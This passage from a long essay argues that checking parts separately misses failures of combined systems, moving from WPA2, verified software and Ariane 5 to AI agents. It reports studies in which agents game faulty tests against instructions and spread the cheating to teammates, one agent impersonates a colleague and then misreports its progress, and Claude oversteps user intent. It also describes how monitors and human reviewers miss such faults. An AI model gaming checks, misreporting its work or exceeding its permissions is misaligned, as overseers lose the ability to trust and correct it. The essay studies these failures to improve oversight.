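The two proofs can be combined only if a device never reinstalls a key it is already using. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger explain in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) that, under the standard, a device knows a key once it has derived it but can encrypt with it only after installing it. The 2005 proof concerned the key's secrecy and did not cover when a device installs it. The key remains secret in the basic attack, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green concludes that people had closely examined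 the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had closely examined the two together.

### Bugs around verified programs

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, usually with another program that checks every step of the proof. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes spectacular advances in the technique but also considerable disagreement about how practical it is.

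*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, which programmers often get wrong because messages can arrive late and servers can crash. The prototypes' developers had proved that the code followed the intended protocol. The proofs didn't cover the *shim layer*, a small amount of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

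The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong data.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing guarantees that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of these bugs arose because the surrounding code did not provide what the verified code needed. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, was correct for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and could overwrite a newer one. In one test, a user could read a reply but not the request it answered.

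The zero in the last row is as important as the 16. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. Three systems and 16 bugs are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but the proofs evidently worked for the code they covered.

### Leveson's view of safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that checking a system's parts does not show that the system is safe. Her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014), calls safety "a system property, not a component property". The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". Such accidents result from problems in the system's design and in how its components interact, and computers add to both.

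Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, illustrates the difference between safety and reliability with a gun. It works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert, pointed away from oneself. Similarly, Ariane's inertial unit ran practically the same software on two rockets but was safe on one and destroyed the other, a difference nobody could have found by examining the unit alone.

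Leveson proposes starting instead with the losses people want to prevent. Engineers then identify the *hazards*, the states of the system that can lead to those losses, and design the whole system, including its staff and management, to control them. For Ariane 5, one hazard would be losing all information about the rocket's direction in flight. An engineer who started from that hazard would have had to ask what could stop both units at once, and identical software is a fairly obvious answer, at least in hindsight.

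This account also makes it harder to justify relying on a track record. Leveson writes that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability, and that a long run of success tends to make people overconfident. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board presumed that the useless alignment routine stayed in the software because the engineers thought it unwise to change a program that had worked well on Ariane 4. To see that this record didn't cover Ariane 5, they would have had to know that the difference in flight paths mattered to this unit.

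### The reply that the specifications were wrong

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, is more optimistic about finding such problems in advance. In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, he treats unexpected behaviour in a system as a result of ignorance, which engineers can identify and reduce. He describes one proposal to rate how little engineers know about each component, work out how this ignorance adds up across the system, and replace any component that contributes too much with a simpler, better-understood one.

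On this view, the failures show that engineers checked the parts against the wrong specifications, not that checking parts is inadequate. The official investigations partly support this. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors of specification and design, and recommended including flight paths in specifications. It also thought every critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, which would have shown that the inertial unit was unsuitable for Ariane 5's path. JPL similarly concluded that testing the touchdown software on its own would have caught the fault if the software's requirements had included protection against false signals from the legs.

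The reply is right about each case, but it depends on somebody knowing what to put in the specification. Studying the inertial unit more closely would not have revealed how fast Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed, because that is a fact about the rocket. On Mars Polar Lander, the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals, was not at the reviews of the touchdown code. Such gaps persisted partly because of a lack of money. The project had about half the budget of an earlier Mars landing, many of its staff worked 60-hour weeks, and JPL's board found that communication between groups had broken down.

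Cryptographers disagree about how hard it was to find the missing assumption in WPA2. Green thinks protocols like this are near the limit of what people can reason about, and that the number of cases grows exponentially as designers add components. A commenter on *Falling through the KRACKs* disagreed, saying it would have been easy to put the proofs together if the standards body had asked for it. Later events favour Green. The standards body adopted a countermeasure after the 2017 attack, and Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it the following year. In 2020, Cremers and colleagues published the first proof that a patched version resists these attacks. They wrote that WPA2's interacting mechanisms offer "little hope for modular reasoning", so they modelled the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode together. They also had to let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, which a traditional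 analysis of this kind would have ruled out by assuming perfect encryption.

Leveson and the people who blame specifications would ask engineers to do much of the same work. The Ariane board recommended both better specifications and complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust a specification to be complete.

### When checking the parts is enough

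A property is *compositional* for a given way of joining parts if the whole always has it when every part does. For example, a toy contains no lead if none of its components contain lead and assembly adds none. Similarly, in double-entry bookkeeping, if debits equal credits in every transaction, they are equal in the whole ledger, and an auditor can check the transactions in any order. Weighing less than a kilogram is not compositional, since two 700-gram parts weigh 1.4 kilograms together.

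Most properties that engineers care about are harder than these, because a part works correctly only under certain conditions. Computer scientists deal with this through *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They write

$$\langle A\rangle\; M\; \langle G\rangle$$

to mean that component $M$ guarantees property $G$ as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption $A$. This matches how Fonseca and colleagues define a specification, as the properties a system must have together with assumptions about its environment. The simplest rule for joining two components is

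$$\frac{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1\; \langle A\rangle \qquad \langle A\rangle\; M_2\; \langle G\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle G\rangle}$$

The statements above the line are premises, the statement below it is the conclusion, and $M_1 \parallel M_2$ means the two components running together. "True" is an assumption that always holds, so it places no requirement on the surroundings. The rule means that if the first component always provides what the second needs, and the second works properly whenever it gets what it needs, then the two work properly together. Engineers can check each premise separately without examining the combined system.

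For Ariane, let $M_2$ be the inertial unit and $M_1$ the rest of the rocket, including the path it flies. $G$ is that the unit sends correct data throughout the flight. If $b(t)$ is the horizontal bias at time $t$, the assumption $A$ that matters here is that

$$-32{,}768 \le b(t) \le 32{,}767$$

for as long as the alignment routine runs. As far as this fault is concerned, the premise $\langle A\rangle\, M_2\, \langle G\rangle$ was true, and the tests and the Ariane 4 flights supported it. For Ariane 4, $\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1\, \langle A\rangle$ was true as well, with room to spare. The missing premise was the same statement about Ariane 5. It was false, and the engineers could have found this out by comparing the planned path with the limit of the 16-bit format.

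The engineers had come close to writing $A$ down when they listed the seven variables at risk. But they did not explain in the program why they left three unprotected, and the board found that the volume of other documents hid the decision from outside reviewers. Someone adapting the unit for a new rocket would not have known there was a premise to recheck.

The rule simplifies the situation, because each component relies on the other. The rocket's path depends on its steering, which depends on data from the inertial unit, and the unit in turn relies on the rocket staying on its planned path. Reasoning about such components can be circular. If two people at a door each promise to go through once the other has, both can keep their promise without either of them moving. Engineers can avoid the circle by arguing forward in time. If the unit's data have been correct up to now, the rocket stays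 on its planned path for the next moment, and if the rocket has been on its planned path up to now, the data stay correct for the next moment. On Ariane 4 this argument holds until the end of the alignment routine. On Ariane 5 it fails about 30 seconds after lift-off, because the planned path itself takes $b(t)$ past the limit.

The same analysis applies to WPA2. The encryption proof assumes that nonces never repeat under one key, but the handshake proof guarantees only that the key is secret. So although both proofs are correct, the rule supports no conclusion about the two together.

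Local checking therefore works when someone has written down each part's assumptions and shown that the other parts satisfy them. It also requires that the parts affect each other only in ways the specifications describe. WPA2 makes this difficult because several of its mechanisms share the same counters. Cremers and colleagues contrast it with TLS 1.3, a protocol for securing internet connections whose design is relatively easy to analyze. Machine-checked mathematics is easier still, because a theorem's assumptions are part of its statement and a later change in operating conditions, such as a new flight path, cannot make them false.

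### What carries over to AI agents

The refund agent's double payment has the same structure as these failures. The order lookup was only guaranteed to report refunds in its own database, but the correct decision depended on whether the shop had compensated the customer in any form.

A shop that tests its AI agent with a simulated payment system learns nothing about faults in the real one. The Ariane project's tests had the same limitation, because they ran the main computer with simulated inertial units.

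Assume-guarantee reasoning can also help with the parts of an agent that are ordinary software. The shop's payment program can enforce the €200 limit whatever the model writes, so in the notation above its assumption about the model is "true", and nobody needs to understand the model to rely on the limit. If the program also handles store credits, it can block a second payment for the same fault. But these guarantees cover only what the designers thought to include. A limit of €200 per refund, with no other rule, still lets an agent that handles 4,000 refunds a day wrongly pay out up to €800,000 a day.

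The language model itself has no specification, so there is no $A$ or $G$ to put into the rule. The shop's standing instructions are not a substitute, because they describe what the shop wants the model to do without guaranteeing that it will do it. They also contain terms, such as "faulty goods", that have no exact definition.

The inputs are just as hard to specify. One bug in Verdi let a user hide a second command inside a request, which programmers can prevent with a strict format that separates commands from data. But a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one continuous text, and the customer can write anything, including something that looks like an instruction.

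The reply to Leveson, that engineers should write a better specification, is therefore much weaker for AI agents than it was for rockets. It was useful advice for the Ariane engineers, who could have added the flight path to the specification and tested the unit against it. Developers can measure how often a language model behaves well under the conditions they test, but that frequency is not a guarantee that another component can rely on. Theorems about AI agents also show that some safety properties can fail when components are combined, even if each component has them. In those cases, specifying each component would not be enough.

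Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is also harder for a language model than for a rocket. The Ariane board began work on 13 June 1996 and published its report on 19 July. It had traced the loss of the rocket to a single unprotected conversion and identified which number was too large and why. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and there is usually no single instruction for an investigator to find and correct.

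## Whether acceptable steps add up to acceptable behaviour in AI agents

One of the shop's agents can issue store credits and another can refund cards. If each handles a given fault only once, neither can pay a customer twice for the same fault, but the two together can. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves more generally that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither could reach alone.

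### Two safe agents and a forbidden outcome

Spera describes an agent by its set of capabilities, and a system by rules under which certain capabilities together produce another. The *closure* of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is every capability an agent with those in $A$ can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

The smallest case has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which only $f$ is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. Then

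$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

An agent with only $u_1$ is safe, and so is an agent with only $u_2$, because the rule requires both. If the two agents pool their capabilities, they can reach $f$. At the shop, $u_1$ is issuing credits, $u_2$ is refunding cards and $f$ is paying twice.

The proof needs a rule with at least two joint requirements. If every rule needed only one capability, one of the two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together. The proof also assumes that the agents pool their capabilities and that a capability, once gained, is never lost. The shop could make that last assumption false with a shared ledger that allows one payment per fault, since issuing the credit would then use up the right to a refund. Spera claims that better design of the components cannot repair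 the failure. This is true if the designers of each component ignore the other components, but the ledger does repair it, and designing the ledger requires someone who considers both agents together.

Spera concedes that the example is deliberately simple and that the fact it illustrates isn't new, since security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades. The framework's remedy is to check the agents' pooled capabilities, because a group is safe exactly when those are safe. A program can compute the closure of the pooled set quickly, but somebody has to write down the rules first. The check also covers what agents could do, whether or not they ever do it, so the shop's two agents and many useful assistants would fail it even if they never paid anybody twice.

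Spera examined 900 runs in which agents used several tools, drawn from two public collections, and found joint requirements in 42.6% of them. Most such requirements are harmless, as when booking a flight takes both a price and a visa check. The theorem's main condition is therefore common, but the 42.6% is not a rate of harm.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) treat an agent as a language model joined to a computer that can run any program, and argue that no general method can verify that such agents are safe. They imagine an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program ever finishes, which no general method can do for all programs. They add that agents proven safe individually may still behave unsafely as a group.

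Real agents have limited time and memory, so simulating one would in principle settle whether it is safe, as long as people define danger in a way a program can check. But this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists believe no program can solve it efficiently in every case. These results rule out a practical method that is right about every agent. People can still prove something about one simple system, such as the shop's €200 limit, and the results don't show how often acceptable steps combine badly in practice.

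### How often tests find it

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects, where an agent could edit files and run commands. In 289 tasks, the project contained a malicious instruction. In another 186, nobody intended harm but a risky shortcut was available. In the remaining 241, notes in the project showed that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

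The researchers excluded runs in which the agent failed or refused without good reason. In the remaining runs, a sequence of individually plausible actions led to harm 21.0% of the time, averaged over the models. The rate ranged from 5.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

To decide whether a run was harmful, fixed rules compared the agent's commands with a list for each task and checked what had changed in the project. The rules identified about 70% of the harmful runs, and a language model judged the rest. People audited 360 of the model's decisions about outcomes and agreed with 350.

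But the audit did not cover the label behind the 21.0% figure. A model assigned that label by answering a one-line question about whether the harm was "compositional", and automatic checks for known patterns could assign it too. Nobody compared these answers with human judgement, so the 21.0% average could be quite inaccurate. The judge's errors are less likely to explain a more than sixfold difference between models, because it assessed them all in the same way.

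Every task contained a hazard, so 21.0% is not an estimate for ordinary use. Across all the models, 73.8% of runs were harmful, and fewer than three in ten of those had the sequence label. In the rest, a careful reader could presumably have objected to a single action. For example, one task was to clear one project's old files from a shared machine, and the quickest tool deleted every project's files.

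In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on risky tasks from six scientific fields. They found 80 runs in which an existing monitor, checking tool calls one at a time, approved every call, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the whole run unsafe. The researchers' own verifier, a language model that reads each proposed call together with all the earlier ones before the call runs, caught 63 of the 80 runs (78.8%). It caught only 9 of 14 in information science, perhaps because harm there follows different patterns from the laboratory work the researchers had mainly designed it for.

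GPT-4o's verdicts determined which runs counted as unsafe. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.81 (1 would be perfect) in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. If it wrongly labelled 16 of the 80 runs unsafe, the verifier would have caught between 47 and 63 of the 64 that really were unsafe, or 73% to 98%, so this kind of error changes the result only moderately.

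The opposite error is more worrying, because the 80 runs exclude any unsafe run that both the monitor and GPT-4o passed, and nobody knows how many of those there were. This monitor's approval also doesn't mean that each call was acceptable, since a better-informed reader might have stopped some of the 80 runs at a single call.

### Changes to the scaffold that interact

Some agents update parts of their own scaffold (or "harness"), such as their memory, instructions and tools, as they gain experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In its example, one update adds an employee called Bob to a group with access to bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Bob gets access to that account only if both updates are made.

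The researchers ran each request with the original scaffold, with each update alone and with both together. They counted a pair of updates only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its job. This study is the best controlled of these studies because it separates the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts.

| Benchmark | Pairs safe separately | Unsafe together | Rate |
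|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update and each pair had passed. Testing every pair is therefore not enough, and the number of combinations grows fast as versions are added. If memory, instructions and tools each have ten versions, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three. With a hundred versions of each, there are more than a million combinations.

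This study relied less on judgements made by a model than the other two studies did, because the researchers examined the agents' tool calls and their effects where these were available. Only Agent-SafetyBench, which supplied two of the 43 failing pairs, had a model as its official judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates still don't apply to real systems. They used a single model, Qwen3-32B, and the AgentDojo pairs came from ten combinations of updates, tried on 60 versions of one request to calculate a refund.

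Someone might approve one update in March and the other in May. Both approvals would be reasonable on the evidence available at the time, just as both proofs behind WPA2 were correct.

### Errors that start early and cheating that spreads

A run can also fail because one bad step influences many reasonable ones after it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the point where the error entered. The median entry point was 18% of the way through the run, and in 74 of the runs the agents kept the faulty information and reused it.

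In their running example, which comes from a separate collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who opened the trace at turn 50 would see an agent waiting for an answer and find nothing odd about it.

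This is only weak evidence that acceptable steps add up to bad behaviour, because the step that introduced the error was usually faulty in itself. In 42% of the runs the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up. In 72%, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so a good reader might have caught it, though in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence.

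In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged something wrong, but no response fully removed the faulty information. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief that had spoiled the old one.

A version of Claude did all the annotation, and no one checked how far people would agree. For 88 of the runs, earlier researchers had marked the decisive mistake by hand, and the step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of it in 59% of cases. Some difference is expected because an error can enter before the decisive step. But Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to spot than it would be for someone watching live.

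Bad behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they can't have been copying one another. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A person reviewing the instructions would have had little reason to object to it.

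From the second round on, every agent could see in the record which of its teammates' code had been accepted, so the others could copy one agent's successful cheat. A good track record is less reassuring when bad habits can spread like this. The shop's estimate from 4,000 refunds without an error depends on refunds going wrong independently of each other, and they don't if one agent's bad habit can reach the others within a day.

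A reader of one agent's trace could see that the agent had written its code to pass a faulty test. To find out why so many agents did this, the reader would have to compare agents and vary the instructions, as Vaid did.

### Reviewing sequences instead of steps

People who favour readable steps can reply that these results are a reason to review whole sequences rather than give up on readability. The verifier in *SciTrace* found most of the unsafe runs by reading the same calls that the step-by-step monitor had approved, which supports this reply.

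Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which updates are influencing the current action and checks the combination before the action takes effect. With the monitor, 2 of the 157 AgentDojo pairs still caused harm, as did 1 of the 1,243 Agent Security Bench pairs and none of the Agent-SafetyBench pairs. It checked between a fifth and a third of all actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Retesting the whole scaffold after each update missed 6 of the 157 AgentDojo pairs, because a test reveals only the combinations that come into play while it runs.

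Checking whole sequences could also save people a lot of reading. Suppose 4 of the shop's 4,000 daily refunds are wrong as a whole even though each step is acceptable, and a sequence check catches 79% of these but also flags 5% of the good ones. Staff would receive about 200 flagged runs, three of them real problems. At two minutes each, reading these would take about seven hours, compared with 133 for all 4,000. The 5% is a guess, because Swaminathan and colleagues tested their verifier on risky tasks, which give little indication of how often it would stop harmless work.

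The reply is right that none of these studies is an argument against readable records, which most of the successful checks relied on. But accepting it means accepting that approving each step separately is not enough, and leaving most of the reviewing to programs that people then have to trust. The verifier missed 17 of the 80 unsafe runs and did worst in the field its designers had thought about least.

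Somebody also has to decide where a sequence begins and ends. A reviewer will see the double payment for the coffee machine only if they treat the refund and the phone agent's earlier run as one sequence. Grouping the shop's records by order number would put the store credit next to the refund, but grouping them by agent or by day would keep them apart.

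## Whether people find the fault when every step is shown

Even if the store credit and the card refund appeared side by side, somebody at the shop would still have to notice that the customer was being refunded twice. In 2026, several research groups gave people an agent's work to check, showed them how the agent had done it, and counted the faults these people found.

### Checking a web agent's answers

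*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace shows the plan, each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that timed out or had technical problems, participants working with the agent got the wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the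 right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace available beside them. The researchers prepared the displays by hand, and participants judged whether the agent's final answer was correct.

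| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged properly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer with a short justification, linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What a correct answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the flowchart did worst, and it is the closest of the three to a plain list of readable steps. People who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the process looked reasonable, or that they would have done it much the same way. The shop's employee could say the same about steps 1 to 5 of the refund.

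For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new people judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

They got 35 of 48 judgements right with the standard trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report such differences as Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For accuracy, $g$ was 0.18. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard trace. Individual times typically varied by about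 62 seconds, and $g$ was −0.65.

The paper's averages also imply, though it doesn't say so, that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the standard trace or the new interface. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. When they missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 ($g$ = 0.85).

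Twelve participants are too few to estimate any of these effects precisely. The 95% interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no gain, and the interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. One plausible cause of the misplaced confidence is the column of green check marks, which repeated the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said it was possible to verify particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete, and the same problem applies to the statement "no refund on record".

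If anything, the study probably overstates how well people check answers in everyday use. Participants knew that judging the answer was their whole job, and many used the browser to do the task themselves.

### Where a check breaks down

People may miss a fault because they don't look, look in the wrong place, or see it but don't understand it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separated these possibilities. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible defect, so an automatic check failed and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. Participants could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They were told in the instructions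 that the check covered only basic functions.

People readily identified the visible defects. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones for which the researchers had results (39%).

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. With a €50 charge and a €50 refund, the code returns 50 instead of zero, so a test like this would reveal the fault, while rerunning the supplied example would not. The researchers traced how far each person got towards such a test. The 43 failures divide as follows.

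| Where the check stopped | Defects left in |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the automatic check | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| A test of a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| A result that exposed the defect, which the person didn't recognise | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to repair it | 4 |

Laziness explains little of this, since people did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced a result that could have exposed the defect, though people who had such a result usually understood it.

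People's confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect, since in 79% of the failures they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Programming skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixing 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

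The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. These were also deliberate defects in short programs, and a fault in a large project would normally be harder to find.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence.

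### Approving one command at a time

Many agents ask permission before they run a command, which gives the overseer a real veto. But they may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts at the time. The figure was 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

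A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. If 4 of the shop's 4,000 daily refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of the refunds, and a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right 99.9% of the time. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to plant a fault and see whether they catch it.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding exercise without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused six that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only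 about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace permission prompts with the automated check as the default for most subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and nobody's data was at risk, so they may have cared less than an engineer with access to a live database would. But even if that engineer caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, about 59% would still get through. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the company still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

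That check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return, partly to prevent the agent from persuading the check to make a bad decision. When the engineers left this material in, the check did worse on the cases where Claude had overstepped. They suspect a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. This was a small test of a machine, but people in the web-agent studies also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process sounded sensible.

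### Reviewing the plan instead

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole job, compared with 3% of single commands. They see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they had in mind. To judge a command in the middle of a run, they have to remember what it is for.

However, users may reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they want a different approach or changed their minds after seeing their request written out. Anthropic reports no test with faults planted in plans, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans but not that they judge them well.

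A good plan can also go wrong in execution. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put much of their effort into preparation, setting limits on what the agent could do, drafting plans with it and breaking large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. One said that only the end result mattered and "I don't care what it does in between". Afterwards, many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

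Nobody at the shop would have rejected a plan for the coffee-machine refund, but carrying it out still meant paying twice.

The developers took other shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, although code with silent defects can pass. They skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, some trusted the agent, a form of the automation bias that overseers should be aware of under Article 14. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

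Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. One developer instead read and approved every line, because their colleagues would rely on knowing exactly what the code did. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Live monitoring matters more for an agent that works for hours, and the interviews contain little evidence about how people do it.

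### Finding the faulty step afterwards

An investigator's job is easier than a reviewer's in one respect, because the investigator knows something went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected complete logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several models worked together. Three experts then had to name the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

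A run may contain several mistakes that don't matter, so the experts needed a definition of the one that does. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ mean that the run $\tau$ failed and $Z(\tau) = 0$ that it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$ and everything after that had been adjusted to match. The mistake at step $t$ is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

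and the experts had to find the earliest decisive mistake. The log contains only $\tau$. To identify the step, a reader has to work out how a run that never happened would have ended, which is the kind of what-if question that Beisbart's Susan couldn't answer about her simulation.

The experts spent about 84 hours in total on 184 failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Sometimes they had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The best automated method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the faulty step was right in 14.2%.

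Automated methods have improved since. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a system that, on a different set of logs, identifies a step within five steps of the decisive one in 72.8% of cases. That is useful to someone who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but a pointer to a later step may come too late to stop the run. The system identifies the decisive step or one of the three before it in 50.2% of cases.

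Better tools can help people as well. In the user study in *AgentStepper* (2026), twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for bugs in the scaffolds of two coding agents, with twelve minutes for each. Those with the full logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, while those with an interactive debugger, which let them move through the run event by event, succeeded in 6 of 10. The two groups had almost the same median scores, 64% and 67%, on questions about what another agent had done during a run.

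One of the bugs shows why the debugger helped so much. This bug kept the agent's changes from reaching the program's files, although the tool returned a message that they had. The debugger showed the actual file changes beside each step, so a user could see that there were none. To find this bug, people needed evidence from outside the agent's account, which a clearer presentation of that account would not have supplied.

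Outside such experiments, it is often hard to tell whether a diagnosis is right. *DiLLS* (2026) tested layered summaries of multi-agent runs and found it difficult to establish correct answers for marking participants' diagnoses. It asked participants to support each diagnosis with evidence instead.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

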